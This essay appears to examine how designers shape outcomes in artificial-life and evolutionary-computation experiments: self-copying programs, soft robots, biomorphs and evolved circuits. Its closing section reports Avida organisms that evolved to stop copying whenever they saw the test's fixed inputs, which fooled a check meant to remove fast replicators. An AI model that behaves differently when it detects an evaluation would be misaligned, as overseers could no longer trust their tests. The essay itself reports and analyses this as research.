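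The length of the shortest self-copier probably explains much of the difference. In the first version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself. The shortest self-copiers that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write were 60 bytes in SUBLEQ and 25 in RSUBLEQ4. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular sequence is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Many other sequences may also work, but they saw none arise in billions of executions. They expect length to matter a great deal but not to be the only factor. The Forth results also point to other factors, since the first version succeeded with pairs but failed on the long tape.

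### Finding a self-copier and letting it spread

*Computational Life* attributed the self-copiers mainly to programs modifying themselves and one another. Two results seemed to be good evidence for this. Takeovers were about as frequent without random mutation, and only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within the first 128 rounds, which suggested that few soups started with a working self-copier.

But at that time the team could recognise self-copiers only after they had filled the soup. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google group, tested individual programs directly. They ran each one with random partners, ran its offspring in turn, and checked whether the code survived five such steps. They could then compare BFF with methods in which programs never meet:

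| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in BFF | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction was about six times as effective as uniform random sampling, but sampling with well-chosen odds was about 50 times as effective as interaction. Interaction provided roughly 2.5 bits of active information, and the best odds provided about 8. The researchers used their own knowledge to set these odds. They knew which byte values were instructions, and they included 64 because programs are 64 bytes long and a copier has to write exactly 64 bytes away.

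Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an especially powerful way to find self-copiers. Self-copiers do need interaction to spread, since a program that never interacts with another cannot replace it. Implicit selection therefore explains why the soup fills with copies, while the first copier can arise by chance because copiers are short in BFF's language. This fits with Koza's earlier discovery of self-copying programs by random search in Lisp, which *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes.

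Experimenters can also reject a result when the system has no fitness score. *Computational Life* describes an earlier soup, by Walter Fontana, in which functions acted on one another to produce new functions. The identity function, which returns whatever it receives, often took over because applying it to itself produces another copy. Some experimenters changed the rules to exclude it, much as Sims corrected his score.

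### Genesis: switching the score off

These systems never had a fitness score, so they cannot show what happens when a working one is removed. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, tried this in a system called Genesis, where 512 agents live on a grid of simulated chemicals that react and spread. Each agent senses the chemicals around it and its own energy, and can move, secrete a chemical or do nothing. The first version scored agents by how fast they gained energy. The second reduced the weight of this score to zero over 2,000 generations.

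Seven of 12 runs remained active after the score was gone, meaning that some genetic changes continued to arise and persist. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 80 per cent. The paper gives no rate for runs that kept the score, so it does not show how much activity depended on the score.

The activity also depended on a regulator and an archive. Every genome carries a penalty that rises with its length, and the system rejects offspring whose penalty is too high. The regulator tightens or loosens such constraints to keep between 70 and 90 per cent of the population viable. The archive stores unusual genotypes, puts them back when novelty falls, and prunes lineages that crowd out the others. Removing either one raised the failure rate from 41.7 per cent to above 90 per cent, an increase of more than 48 percentage points. The paper does not report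 how many runs the higher figure is based on.

Sharma argues that the cost is not a fitness function because nothing ranks the offspring that meet the limit. This distinction between meeting a threshold and competing is reasonable, but it applies less well to the archive. The archive's rule restores unusual genotypes and prunes dominant lineages, so the designer has built in a preference for variety.

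In all the successful runs, the variety of behaviour levelled off. A third version tested whether it would keep growing if agents could change their surroundings by secreting a chemical. In ten control runs, agents used the energy needed for secretion, but the program did not release the chemical. Complexity did not grow in these runs or in ten others where the chemical was released. The control is well designed because the two conditions differ only in the chemical's effect.

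The fourth version replaced the list-like genome with a generative encoding, a small network that generates the agent's controller. It also grouped similar agents into species, which the paper says protects new designs from "fitter incumbents" through "fitness sharing". That technique normally divides a score among similar candidates, and the paper does not explain what the agents share when there is no score. Genomes grew more complex after these changes, but the evidence comes from four preliminary runs, and the encoding and the species rule changed together.

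Most of the tests on the fifth version used a single random seed. Its controllers grew from about 52 nodes to 467 while their environments also evolved, and a run that capped them at 52 nodes stagnated. The large network kept working until more than 80 per cent of its connections were removed. Sharma interprets the collapse at 90 per cent as a sign that function was spread throughout the network, but the result also suggests that most of the connections were dispensable. This is a short, single-author conference paper, and other groups would need to repeat these later results before anyone could rely on them.

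Removing the score from Genesis shifted the designer's influence to the constraints, the regulator and the archive. Without a score, a designer can no longer specify the result. Avida's reward table shows which functions its designers hoped would evolve. Tierra has no rule that tests for parasites, even though changing a single bit of the ancestor can produce one.

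## Soft robots and drawn creatures: what the encoding makes likely

With or without a fitness score, selection can act only on the candidates that mutation produces, and those depend on the encoding. Two encodings that allow nearly the same bodies can still make very different ones likely.

### A thousand voxels and two kinds of genome

Sims and most of the researchers who followed him built their creatures from rigid blocks. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues suspected that rigid parts and unsuitable encodings explained why evolved creatures had not become obviously more complex in nearly twenty years. They evolved soft robots in a simulator and compared a direct encoding with a generative one.

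Each robot occupies a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of cubes, or voxels. A voxel is either empty or made of one of four materials. Two act like muscle, changing volume by 20 per cent in a regular cycle, and one swells while the other shrinks. The other two are passive, one soft and one stiff. A robot's score is the distance its centre of mass moves in ten cycles.

The direct encoding has five numbers for each voxel, or 5,000 in all. One number determines whether the voxel exists, and the largest of the other four determines its material. Changing one number affects at most one voxel.

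The generative encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network of mathematical functions. For each voxel, the program feeds the network the voxel's three coordinates and its distance from the centre, and the network returns the same five kinds of number. Suppose the output for the first muscle rises from left to right while the output for the second falls. Every voxel to the right of the point where the two are equal is then the first muscle and every voxel to the left is the second, so two simple slopes produce two solid blocks of muscle. A mutation that moves the crossing point by one voxel changes a whole layer of 100, which would take at least 100 separate mutations in the direct encoding.

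Random direct genomes almost never contain such blocks. If each material is equally likely, the chance that 27 neighbouring voxels are all made of the same material is about 1 in 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

Cheney and colleagues ran each encoding 35 times, with 30 robots per generation for 1,000 generations. The CPPN robots travelled much further than the directly encoded ones, which barely improved. The CPPN robots consisted of large patches, each made of one material, rather like tissues, and the muscle voxels in a patch worked together. The materials in the directly encoded robots still looked randomly scattered, and neighbouring voxels often worked against each other.

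The direct encoding can specify every arrangement of voxels, including the fastest CPPN robot. But it failed because good bodies were extremely rare among those that mutation produced.

The results cannot show how much of the gain in speed came from the encoding alone, because the two encodings also ran under different evolutionary programs. Genesis had a similar problem, since its encoding and species rule changed together. Here, the CPPNs evolved under NEAT, a method that starts with simple networks, adds to them gradually and groups similar ones into species, while the direct genomes evolved under a general-purpose library. Cheney and colleagues credit part of the success to NEAT's simple starting patterns. The patches probably depend less on NEAT, because a small network of smooth functions tends to produce them before any selection.

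### What the palette supplied

Lehman and colleagues list these soft robots among the surprising cases of convergence with biology. One crawls like an inchworm using opposing muscle regions, which they compare to biceps and triceps. Another gallops somewhat like a horse, on long, thin legs that contain stiff, bone-like material.

The designers didn't specify a leg, a gallop or a place for any muscle, but they did supply two kinds of muscle that contract at opposite times, so that opposition didn't have to evolve. Evolution sorted the two kinds into separate regions, placed where they moved the robot forward, and the CPPN made separate regions easy to produce.

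Cheney and colleagues also evolved robots with fewer materials, which shows what each one contributed:

| Materials available | Gaits that evolved | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| One muscle | Simple jumping and bouncing | – |
| The same, plus soft passive material | More complex jumping, and L-shaped walkers that bend at the corner | Significantly faster |
| The same, plus a second muscle with opposite timing | Most of the common gaits | Significantly faster |
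| The same, plus stiff passive material | A few more gaits | No significant change |

The runs rarely used the stiff material, so the galloping robot with "bones" is an exception. A reader who finds it in a collection of anecdotes might think it typical.

The score also affected which gaits evolved. In further runs, the experimenters penalised robots for the number of voxels, the amount of muscle or the number of contacts between voxels. The gaits changed, but speeds stayed roughly the same, although the muscle penalty lowered them somewhat. Three of the gaits, including one in which the robot flaps its limbs like wings, never evolved in the runs without a penalty. A gait can therefore depend on the palette, the encoding and the score together.

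Choosing the materials also left much of the design to evolution. Cheney and colleagues challenged several scientists to design a fast robot by hand from the same voxels and materials, and none of their designs beat the evolved ones. They acknowledge that the sample was too small to count as hard data.

### Biomorphs and the limits of a drawing rule

The biologist Richard Dawkins had used much simpler creatures to show how much an encoding matters. For his book *The Blind Watchmaker* he wrote a program that breeds line drawings, which he called biomorphs. The screen shows a parent surrounded by its mutant offspring, and the user picks one to be the next parent. The program has no written score, and Bullock (2006) describes how the drawings come to reflect the user's taste over time.

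A biomorph has nine genes, each a whole number, and a mutation raises or lowers one of them by 1. Eight genes set the lengths and directions of lines, and the ninth sets the number of rounds of drawing. The program draws a vertical line, then two branches from its end, then two more from the end of each branch, and so on. Eight rounds make 255 lines. The genes define the branches in mirror-image pairs, so every biomorph is symmetrical from left to right. A user could never breed a lopsided one, because no genome produces one.

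Dawkins later added seven genes. Some repeated the body along a line, with small differences between segments, as in a centipede. Others added mirror symmetry in a second plane. He presented the results at the first workshop on artificial life and published them in 1989 as "The Evolution of Evolvability". He recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* that he could immediately breed things like flowers and butterflies. He compares the change to the origin of segmentation in animals. The machinery for building one segment already existed, so a single large mutation could have produced two.

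In his program, however, no mutation produced segmentation. Dawkins writes that he "had to program in" the new gene. By selecting drawings by eye, he could explore any form the drawing rule allowed, but he had to rewrite the program to change the rule. He later developed "arthromorphs" with the Apple programmer Ted Kaehler. In that program, changes this large arose during the run without anyone stepping in, but the two men had based it on segments from the beginning.

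*Emergent Morphology* describes a test of whether selection for locomotion would produce symmetrical bodies when symmetry was not built in. The simulated creatures had genes for the number of limbs and for how each limb branched, and most of the possible bodies were lopsided. After many trial runs, the space of possible bodies seemed too large for symmetry to evolve easily. This suggests that the symmetry of biomorphs is weak evidence of what selection does on its own, although the experiment was not a controlled comparison with them.

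### Counting the genomes behind each drawing

An encoding can also favour some of the forms it allows over others. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, had a computer draw the biomorph for every genome within a limited range of gene values. They counted drawings as the same if they matched on a 30-by-30-pixel grid. About 46 million genomes produced about 10 million different drawings. Roughly 9 million drawings came from two genomes each, but the number of genomes per drawing varied by a factor of more than a million.

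Much of this unevenness comes from the ninth gene. If it stops the drawing after two rounds, the picture is a vertical line with two branches, and only three of the other eight genes affect it. The remaining five can each take any of seven values without changing the picture, so 7⁵, or 16,807, genomes produce it. Reversing the sign of the gene for the branches' width swaps left and right without changing the picture, which doubles the total to about 33,600. If drawing continues for five rounds or more, all eight genes affect the picture, and typically only this reversal leaves it unchanged. A typical two-round picture therefore has nearly 17,000 times as many genomes as a typical five-round one.

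The ninth gene is only part of the explanation. When Martin and colleagues fixed it at 8, some drawings still came from far more genomes than others, and these were again the simple ones. For example, many sets of overlapping lines can produce a plain vertical line.

A breeder can produce the rare drawings by selection, but they are hard to find by chance. Dawkins once bred an insect-like shape without recording its genes, and struggled to find it again even though he remembered the forms it had passed through. To see why, Martin and colleagues chose a beetle-like biomorph that only four of the 46 million genomes produce. The shortest route to it from a dot takes 13 mutations. With 18 possible mutations at each step, the chance of following that particular route at random is about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶, although other routes exist. A breeder who recognises and keeps each useful step can still produce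 it, much as Avida's populations reached EQU through functions that earned smaller rewards.

### Robots that spun towards the light

If two behaviours both solve a problem, evolution is more likely to find the one that more genomes produce. This may explain a result from real robots. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) put eight small two-wheeled robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. No central program selected among them. Each robot broadcast slightly mutated copies of its genes to its neighbours, more often if it had recently reached the lamp, and robots that had done badly were more likely to accept them.

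In the textbook solution, from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, the robot turns towards whichever side the light is on, so it weaves its way forward. In many runs, however, the robots looped, always turning in the same direction and changing only the tightness of the curve. Lehman and colleagues report that, after some analysis, the experimenters found that spinning fills an "extremely large" part of the genetic space and the textbook solution a relatively tiny part.

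The controller is simple enough that this can be checked by arithmetic. Each wheel has a basic speed from −8 to 7 and a second number in the same range, which the controller adds to that speed when the left sensor is the brighter one. Four genes with 16 values each make 65,536 genomes. In 45,800 of them (70 per cent), the robot turns the same way whichever sensor is brighter. In 6,580 it turns towards the brighter side, but only 1,302 of these (2 per cent of all genomes) do so without running either wheel backwards. Many of the 45,800 would circle without ever reaching the lamp, so they are not all good solutions, but they far outnumber the genomes that turn towards the brighter side.

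The starting point also made circling more likely. All four genes began at zero and changed by at most 1 at a time. From there, one change is enough to make a robot circle, while turning towards the brighter side takes at least three.

A hypothetical example shows how abundance alone can decide the outcome. Suppose that 900 of 10,000 genomes spin towards the lamp, 9 steer towards it, and steering scores twice as high. A search that tests 100 genomes at random will typically include about nine that spin, but 91 out of 100 such searches will include none that steer. Those 91 searches would miss steering even if it scored a thousand times as high. After 10,000 random tests, the chance of having missed every steering genome is only about 1 in 8,000, so the higher score can then affect which behaviour is selected.

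It is less certain that abundance decided the outcome in the pen, because looping may have been better. The light sensors updated slowly, so a robot with the textbook steering overshot unless it drove below top speed. Looping robots could go faster. Over six runs of each kind, the evolved robots reached the lamp more often than robots with a hand-tuned version of the textbook solution, with statistical confidence of 93.5 per cent. Lehman and colleagues add that spinning coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners. Watson and colleagues mention abundance only as one of several possible explanations. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a new encoding that made steering as common as spinning, with the same robots, lamp and pen.

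### The arrival of the frequent

Simulations can separate the effects of encoding from those of fitness, which the robot experiments could not do. In 2014 Schaper and Louis used a model of RNA molecules to describe the "arrival of the frequent", in which a common form can take over a population before a fitter but rarer one has appeared.

Martin and colleagues repeated the test with biomorphs. Each population had 500 members, all starting with the same form. Two other forms were fitter, and mutation produced the less fit of these two about 50 times as often as the fitter one. At the mutation rate they used, the common form arose about once every 230 generations and the rare one about once every 12,000. At every fitness value they tried, the rare form was unlikely to appear before one of the two had taken over, and even less likely to be the one that took over.

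The researchers chose conditions that favoured this result. Every other form was lethal, and no single mutation could turn the common form into the rare one. A much larger population would also have produced the rare form sooner. The simulation shows that abundance can outweigh fitness, but not how often it does. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) still describes whether and how such biases steer evolution as an active research topic.

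The evidence about which forms are frequent is better. A monkey typing at random would have to hit 1,000 correct keys in a row to produce "01" repeated 500 times. If it typed into a computer that runs whatever it receives, 21 correct keys would be enough, because a 21-character program can print "01" 500 times. Patterns with short instructions are therefore far more likely to appear when random changes act on the instructions than when they act directly on the pattern. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) defend the claim that biological variation is strongly biased in this way towards forms with simple descriptions.

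RNA provides support for this. An RNA molecule folds into a shape that depends on its sequence. Martin and colleagues cite a study that sorted molecules 126 units long into broad classes of shape. About 10¹² classes are possible, but the 68 in a database of natural, functional RNA are all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. Selection still had to favour useful molecules, but it seems to have acted on only a tiny fraction of the possible shapes.

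Evolution can still produce complex forms despite the bias. The bias limits how frequent any one complex form can be, but many simple forms are rare too, and complex forms are far more numerous. The 9 million biomorphs that are each produced by two genomes together account for roughly 40 per cent of all genomes, so random genomes will often produce one of these biomorphs, but hardly ever the same one twice. Most of the biomorphs that Dawkins printed in his book are probably of this kind.

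### Whether the bias belongs to the designer

These results are a good reason to doubt that every bias in an evolved system comes from its programmer. Dawkins's biomorph program favours simple forms, but so does RNA folding, which nobody programmed. Models of proteins and gene networks show similar patterns. If most encodings have this bias, a designer who picks one of them has not chosen the bias, just as someone who picks a pair of dice has not chosen that seven will be the most common total.

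*Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* makes a similar distinction within biology. Land vertebrates may have five digits because of a chance turn in evolution. If life started again, the usual number might be different, but the bias in RNA should produce the same spectrum of shapes.

This argument works for the general preference for simple forms, but less well for particular forms, because the length of a recipe depends on the language it is written in. The CPPNs for the soft robots could use Gaussian functions, which are symmetric about a central point, and sine functions, which repeat. Symmetry and repetition were easy to describe because someone had included those functions.

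Other biases come from even more specific details. *Morphological Evolution*, a study of evolved robot bodies, used a growth rule that adds segments and never removes them. The random bodies in the first generation were mostly tree-like, which suggests that the rule favoured such shapes. Selection later produced more elongated bodies as well, so it could partly overcome the bias. Some of Krcah's swimmers had a tiny, useless fin. It was left over from a large block early in their evolution, which had shrunk and moved out of the way because his mutations could never delete a body part. Mutations that could delete parts would probably have removed it.

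Designers can also choose an encoding with little bias towards order. With random genes, the soft robots' direct encoding makes a neatly layered body about as likely as any one particular jumble of the same voxels. Cheney and colleagues tried both kinds of encoding, and only the one that favours regular patterns produced good walkers. The designers chose to build the robots from recipes, although they did not have to arrange for forms with short recipes to be common.

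The experiment leaves uncertain how much of a particular robot's form depends on that choice, because it also changed the search method. A cleaner test would keep NEAT and remove only the Gaussian functions from the networks. If symmetrical robots then became much rarer over many runs, the size of the drop would measure how much their symmetry depended on including those functions.

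## Evolved circuits: what the physical environment adds

When a candidate exists only in software, its behaviour follows from its genome and the program that tests it. The behaviour of a candidate made of real electronics also depends on its material, which no designer has described completely. Evolved circuits are therefore a good place to look for behaviour outside the set of possibilities a designer fixed.

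### Telling two tones apart without a clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1997) describes the first circuit to evolve directly on a field-programmable gate array. The chip is a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by writing new bits into its memory. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell can combine signals from its four neighbours with a logic function, pass signals straight across, or both. A genome of 1,800 bits set all 100 cells by a direct encoding.

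Thompson wanted a circuit that gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for another, where the tones were square waves of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second. The task is trivial for a circuit with a clock, which can time each cycle, but he allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes a signal on in less than five billionths of a second, so even a signal that went through all 100 cells in turn would take less than a two-hundredth of one cycle of the faster tone. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

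The program loaded each genome into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the average output voltage. The score was the absolute difference between the averages for the two tones. Thompson had to design this score carefully, because earlier experiments that checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between the chip's two logic levels had failed. He also had to weight the two averages so that useless circuits that merely connected the input to the output scored zero. Otherwise, these circuits scored above zero because of small measurement effects, and evolution got stuck on them.

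None of the 50 random circuits in the first population could do the task at all. After 220 generations the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

### Cells that mattered without a connection

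To find out which cells the final circuit used, Thompson held cells' outputs at fixed values, leaving them fixed if performance did not suffer. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no connected path by which they could affect the output.

Fixing one of these cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect, such as a few unwanted pulses. Fixing another, in the bottom right, degraded the circuit severely. Two active signals passed across that cell, but Thompson had fixed only the output of its logic function, which was not routed anywhere. He suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. As with the homing robot's lamps, a test on the finished circuit does not show that evolution needed these effects.

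The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked across the range in which the population had evolved, about 10 degrees centred on 31 °C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady.

He expected a circuit like this to depend on the particular piece of silicon as well, since no two chips are exactly alike. He tested this by loading the final population into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Two chips from different batches would probably differ more than two regions of one chip, so this test may understate the dependence.

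### What Thompson chose and what he left open

Thompson chose the task, the chip, the corner of the chip to use, the positions of the input and output, the encoding and the score. His most important choice was probably to leave out the clock. A logic gate is a small group of transistors whose voltage normally settles at high or low. Engineers use a clock to make the rest of a circuit wait until the gates have settled, so they can ignore the voltages in between. Without a clock, those voltages can affect the result. Thompson deliberately let the chip's physics affect the result, but he did not specify which physical properties the circuit would use.

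Later analysis suggests that the circuit's timing relied on an analogue property, possibly the small amount of charge that wires and components store as a side effect. Thompson did not model this property in his program or include it in his score.

The 1,800 bits allow about 7 × 10⁵⁴¹ configurations, and the evolved circuit is one of them, just as the pellet robot's walk was one of 64. But the configuration does not fully determine the circuit's behaviour, since the same bits gave a perfect circuit at 31 °C and a faulty one at 43 °C. The same random seed would not necessarily reproduce the run either, because electrical noise affected every score. Unlike any behaviour that evolved in ordinary software, the circuit therefore cannot be fully explained by its program alone.

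### An oscillator that picked up a computer

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports a clearer case of behaviour nobody had asked for. Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times per second. Engineers normally time such circuits with capacitors, but the evolving circuits could use only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

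In early trials he had rewarded only oscillation, which networks of transistors hardly ever produce by chance, so he added a reward for a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. Ten of 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but amplified radio signals from nearby PCs, using the printed tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. They scored well because those signals stayed steady enough over the two milliseconds that the test sampled.

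Part of the cause was a misspecified score, as it was when Sims's creatures fell over. Layzell had guarded against a similar problem. British mains electricity alternates 50 times per second, so in case a circuit picked up the mains, he gave no credit for frequency to signals at or below 60 cycles per second, but he had not thought of the PCs. Sims's creatures, however, fell under a gravity that he had programmed, whereas the radio signal was not an input to Layzell's experiment. Nobody wrote, foresaw or intended the circuit's behaviour, and nobody could have derived it from the genome and the evolutionary program, however long they ran them.

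Other circuits depended on the laboratory in ways that were just as hard to guess. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In an earlier experiment, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was connected, because current flowed to ground through it. The experimenters confirmed this by simulating the circuit with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. The oscillators, however, did not oscillate in simulation, even when the experimenters included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit.

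### Pask's ear

Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that built its own sensor in this way. Bird and Di Paolo (2008) tell its history in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*. In the 1950s the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current through it. Threads of iron grew where the most current flowed. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it attracts more current, while a thread without current tends to dissolve. Because the total current was limited, the threads competed for it.

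One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his friend Stafford Beer tested whether the threads could learn to respond to sound. As a reward they supplied more current, which allowed more growth, but they did not specify what should grow. Beer recalled hanging a microphone out of a London window to pick up the dawn traffic while Pask watched the dish and announced that it was growing an ear. In later experiments Pask trained a network to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He also grew networks that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

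This was growth under reward rather than an evolutionary algorithm, because the dish contained no genomes and made no copies. Pask also chose to have the dish detect sound, so its ability to hear was intended, unlike the radio reception, but he left open how it would do so.

The work is poorly documented. Beer published his recollections in 2001 and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the system. Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. The physical principle is plausible, since vibration can disturb threads in a liquid, but the evolved radio is much better evidence that a device can acquire a sense its designer did not provide.

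### Cariani's argument

Peter Cariani built a general theory around devices like Pask's. In 1991 he proposed that researchers should judge emergence relative to an observer's model of a system. As *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent* (Soler-Adillon, 2019) explains the theory, the observer lists the system's states and the transitions between them, then uses this model to predict what the system will do. Emergence occurs when the system shows behaviour, states or functions that the model did not predict.

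Suppose an observer models Layzell's circuits using only their switch settings and supply voltage. Someone turns off a PC across the room, and one circuit's output changes even though its settings and voltage stay the same. To predict that output, the observer has to add a variable for the PC's radio signal. If an oscillator only surprised the observer by running at an odd frequency, better calculations with the same variables might be enough.

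*Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* (Cariani, 2009) distinguishes combining existing basic elements in new ways from creating new ones. The pellet robot's walk is an example of the first, since it combines two old moves, while a new sense is an example of the second. According to Cariani (1998), devices gain a measure of "epistemic autonomy" from their designers when they can select for themselves which features of the world to respond to.

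According to the argument, simulations cannot do this, and Bird and Layzell explain why. A programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes a sensor, and includes only the aspects of the world that seem relevant, since simulating everything would take too long. A simulated animal might acquire a sense that its ancestors lacked, but only from a list that somebody had already written. Much work on evolving robot sensors has the same limit. *Metasensor* (2024) describes this work as often combining parts from the designer's library.

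Besides real hardware, Bird and Layzell require basic parts that have no fixed function and respond to many kinds of stimulus. The homing robot drove around a real arena, but its designers had decided what each sensor would detect. It could use the light reading in new ways, but it could hardly have developed a sense they had not provided, such as hearing.

### Whether a fixed list excludes novelty

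A program's possible states may be fixed but far too numerous to list. Gershenson notes that weak emergence requires only that no shortcut gives the result, so it does not need new states. The R pentomino seems to meet that condition, although its cells are only ever alive or dead.

Cariani's argument therefore shows at most that simulations produce only new combinations, and these can be more impressive than a new sense. Avida's EQU programs combined instructions that the designers had supplied, but they solved a difficult problem. The evolved radio had a new sense, but it relied on that sense instead of generating its own oscillation, which was the task.

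### Faults that were in the code

Behaviour that exploits simulator errors is a harder test of the argument. Sims's swimmers gained energy from errors in how his program calculated movement over short time steps. Some of Cheney's soft robots moved by vibrating, which exploited another fault in simulated physics.

Errors in how a simulator handles ground contact can make vibration advantageous. Suppose a simulator treats the ground as a stiff spring but checks for contact only once every hundredth of a second. A 100-gram block moving down at 1 metre per second can then sink a centimetre before the spring starts to push. If the spring's stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre, it pushes back as though the block had used 0.1 joules to compress it, even though the block still has all 0.05 joules of its kinetic energy. The block can therefore leave with three times the energy it had on arrival. A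 body that taps the ground rapidly can gain energy this way again and again.

Sims had not meant his simulated water to supply energy, so the swimmers departed from his model of their world and would count as emergent for him. But the time step had always been a variable in his program, and somebody who analysed the code could have calculated the extra energy without adding any states to the list. For that person, the swimmers were only a new combination. Cariani's defenders can fairly say that such exploits are not counterexamples, because the errors were in the code.

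This defence relies on the observer of the simulation having a complete description of the program. An observer with an equally complete description of the chip, the room and the PC would not have to add a variable for the radio signal either. The contrast between simulations and physical devices therefore depends partly on giving the observer of the simulation more information.

There is still a practical difference, because Sims could use a complete description of his program to find and correct his error. Nobody has such a description of Layzell's board, and Layzell's best attempt at one failed to oscillate. But this difference is less fundamental than it looks, because how much of the physical world can affect a candidate is a design choice. The computer that runs a simulation is also made of transistors, and its engineers took precautions that keep heat, stray charge and radio signals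 from affecting its results. Thompson's circuit was open to physical influences because he left out some of these precautions.

### Replies from the builders of simulations

Taylor (2002), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems by Evolved Constraints*, tries to remove the separation between organism and environment that he criticised in Tierra. In his system, EvoCA, the world is a grid of cells that follow a fixed rule, rather like the Game of Life, and a genome can only set the states of certain cells. By default a genome has at most 50 genes for a grid of 408 cells, so it can score well only if the grid's rule helps produce the pattern that Taylor rewards.

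If organisms and environment consist of the same cells, any property of the environment could in principle become part of an organism. Taylor therefore thinks acquiring new senses is less of a problem than others believe. He concedes that EvoCA's genes can act only in predefined ways, because a mechanism outside the grid interprets them. His proposal is a good reply to the claim that programmers must design every sensor, but it doesn't answer the claim that they decide what there is to sense, since no pattern in the grid could come to respond to something outside it, such as a passing lorry.

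In *Reflecting on Open-Ended Evolution*, Stepney and Hoverd (2011) propose letting a program change its own model while it runs. When a new kind of entity appears in the simulation, the program adds a class of object to represent it, so it is not limited to the kinds its programmer defined. Cariani could object that the new class only combines operations already in the programming language. But the evolved radio also combined existing transistors, tracks and switches, which obeyed the same physical laws as before. Whether an element counts as new depends on the level at which the observer describes the system.

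*Evolutionary Innovation Viewed as Novel Physical Phenomena and Hierarchical Systems Building* (Taylor, 2021) suggests a distinction that avoids some of this difficulty. An innovation either captures a physical phenomenon that evolution had not used before or creates a new persistent system. The radio clearly captures a phenomenon. Sims's swimmers seem to as well, because the extra energy was part of the physics of their world whether or not Sims knew about it. On this view, simulations and circuits can innovate in the same way, but a circuit can draw on many more phenomena, including some that nobody has thought of.

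### Physical evolution after the tone circuit

Those extra phenomena are a problem for anyone who wants to use the result, because a circuit that needs a particular soldering iron has little practical use. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Circuits that relied on one chip's peculiarities would score badly. A designer could discourage the use of a physical property without knowing what it was, by making sure that it varied. Thompson hoped that evolution would find general solutions more easily than specialised ones under these conditions, but he was not certain that it would.

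Heiney, Tufte and Nichele (2020), in *On Artificial Life and Emergent Computation in Physical Substrates*, look beyond silicon chips to networks of living neurons and arrays of tiny magnets as possible computers. Such a material must be able to transmit, store and modify information, and most of its possible settings are likely to be useless, so they recommend using evolutionary algorithms to find useful ones. Their paper sets out a research programme and gives no example of a material that developed a new sense. Since their goal is computing power, a material could meet it using only the inputs that the experimenters connected. To meet Cariani's stricter standard, it would have to start using a signal that the experimenters had not connected, as Layzell's board did.

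## Organisms that played dead and robots that misled rivals

An oscilloscope can confirm that a circuit picks up a radio signal, but deception is harder to confirm because the word usually implies that one party makes another believe something false. Researchers and journalists have nevertheless applied the word to self-copying programs in Avida and to small robots with lights. In both cases the designers had set up a situation in which misleading others gave an advantage, so it is unclear whether evolution produced an ability to deceive or only a response that fitted the situation.

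### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers on the EQU experiment, wanted to know how Avida's programs cope with high mutation rates. At these rates, a program can do well by performing tasks that speed up its copying or by becoming robust, so that fewer mutations harm it. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to stop copying speed from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

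Lehman and colleagues report that replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that his test gave every organism the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so mutants that replicated quickly outside the test seemed not to replicate at all during it. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

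Stopping helped an organism only because of two design choices together. The removal rule gave it something to gain by stopping, and the constant numbers let it stop in the test without also stopping in ordinary life. Stopping this way could have almost no drawback. If the inputs were strings of 32 binary digits, as in the EQU experiment, and the response depended on one whole string, a random input would trigger it about once in 4.3 billion times.

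The removal rule also had a gap, because it deleted mutants that copied themselves too fast but kept those that did not copy themselves at all. Ofria had no obvious reason to delete the non-copying mutants, since a program that really cannot copy itself leaves no descendants.

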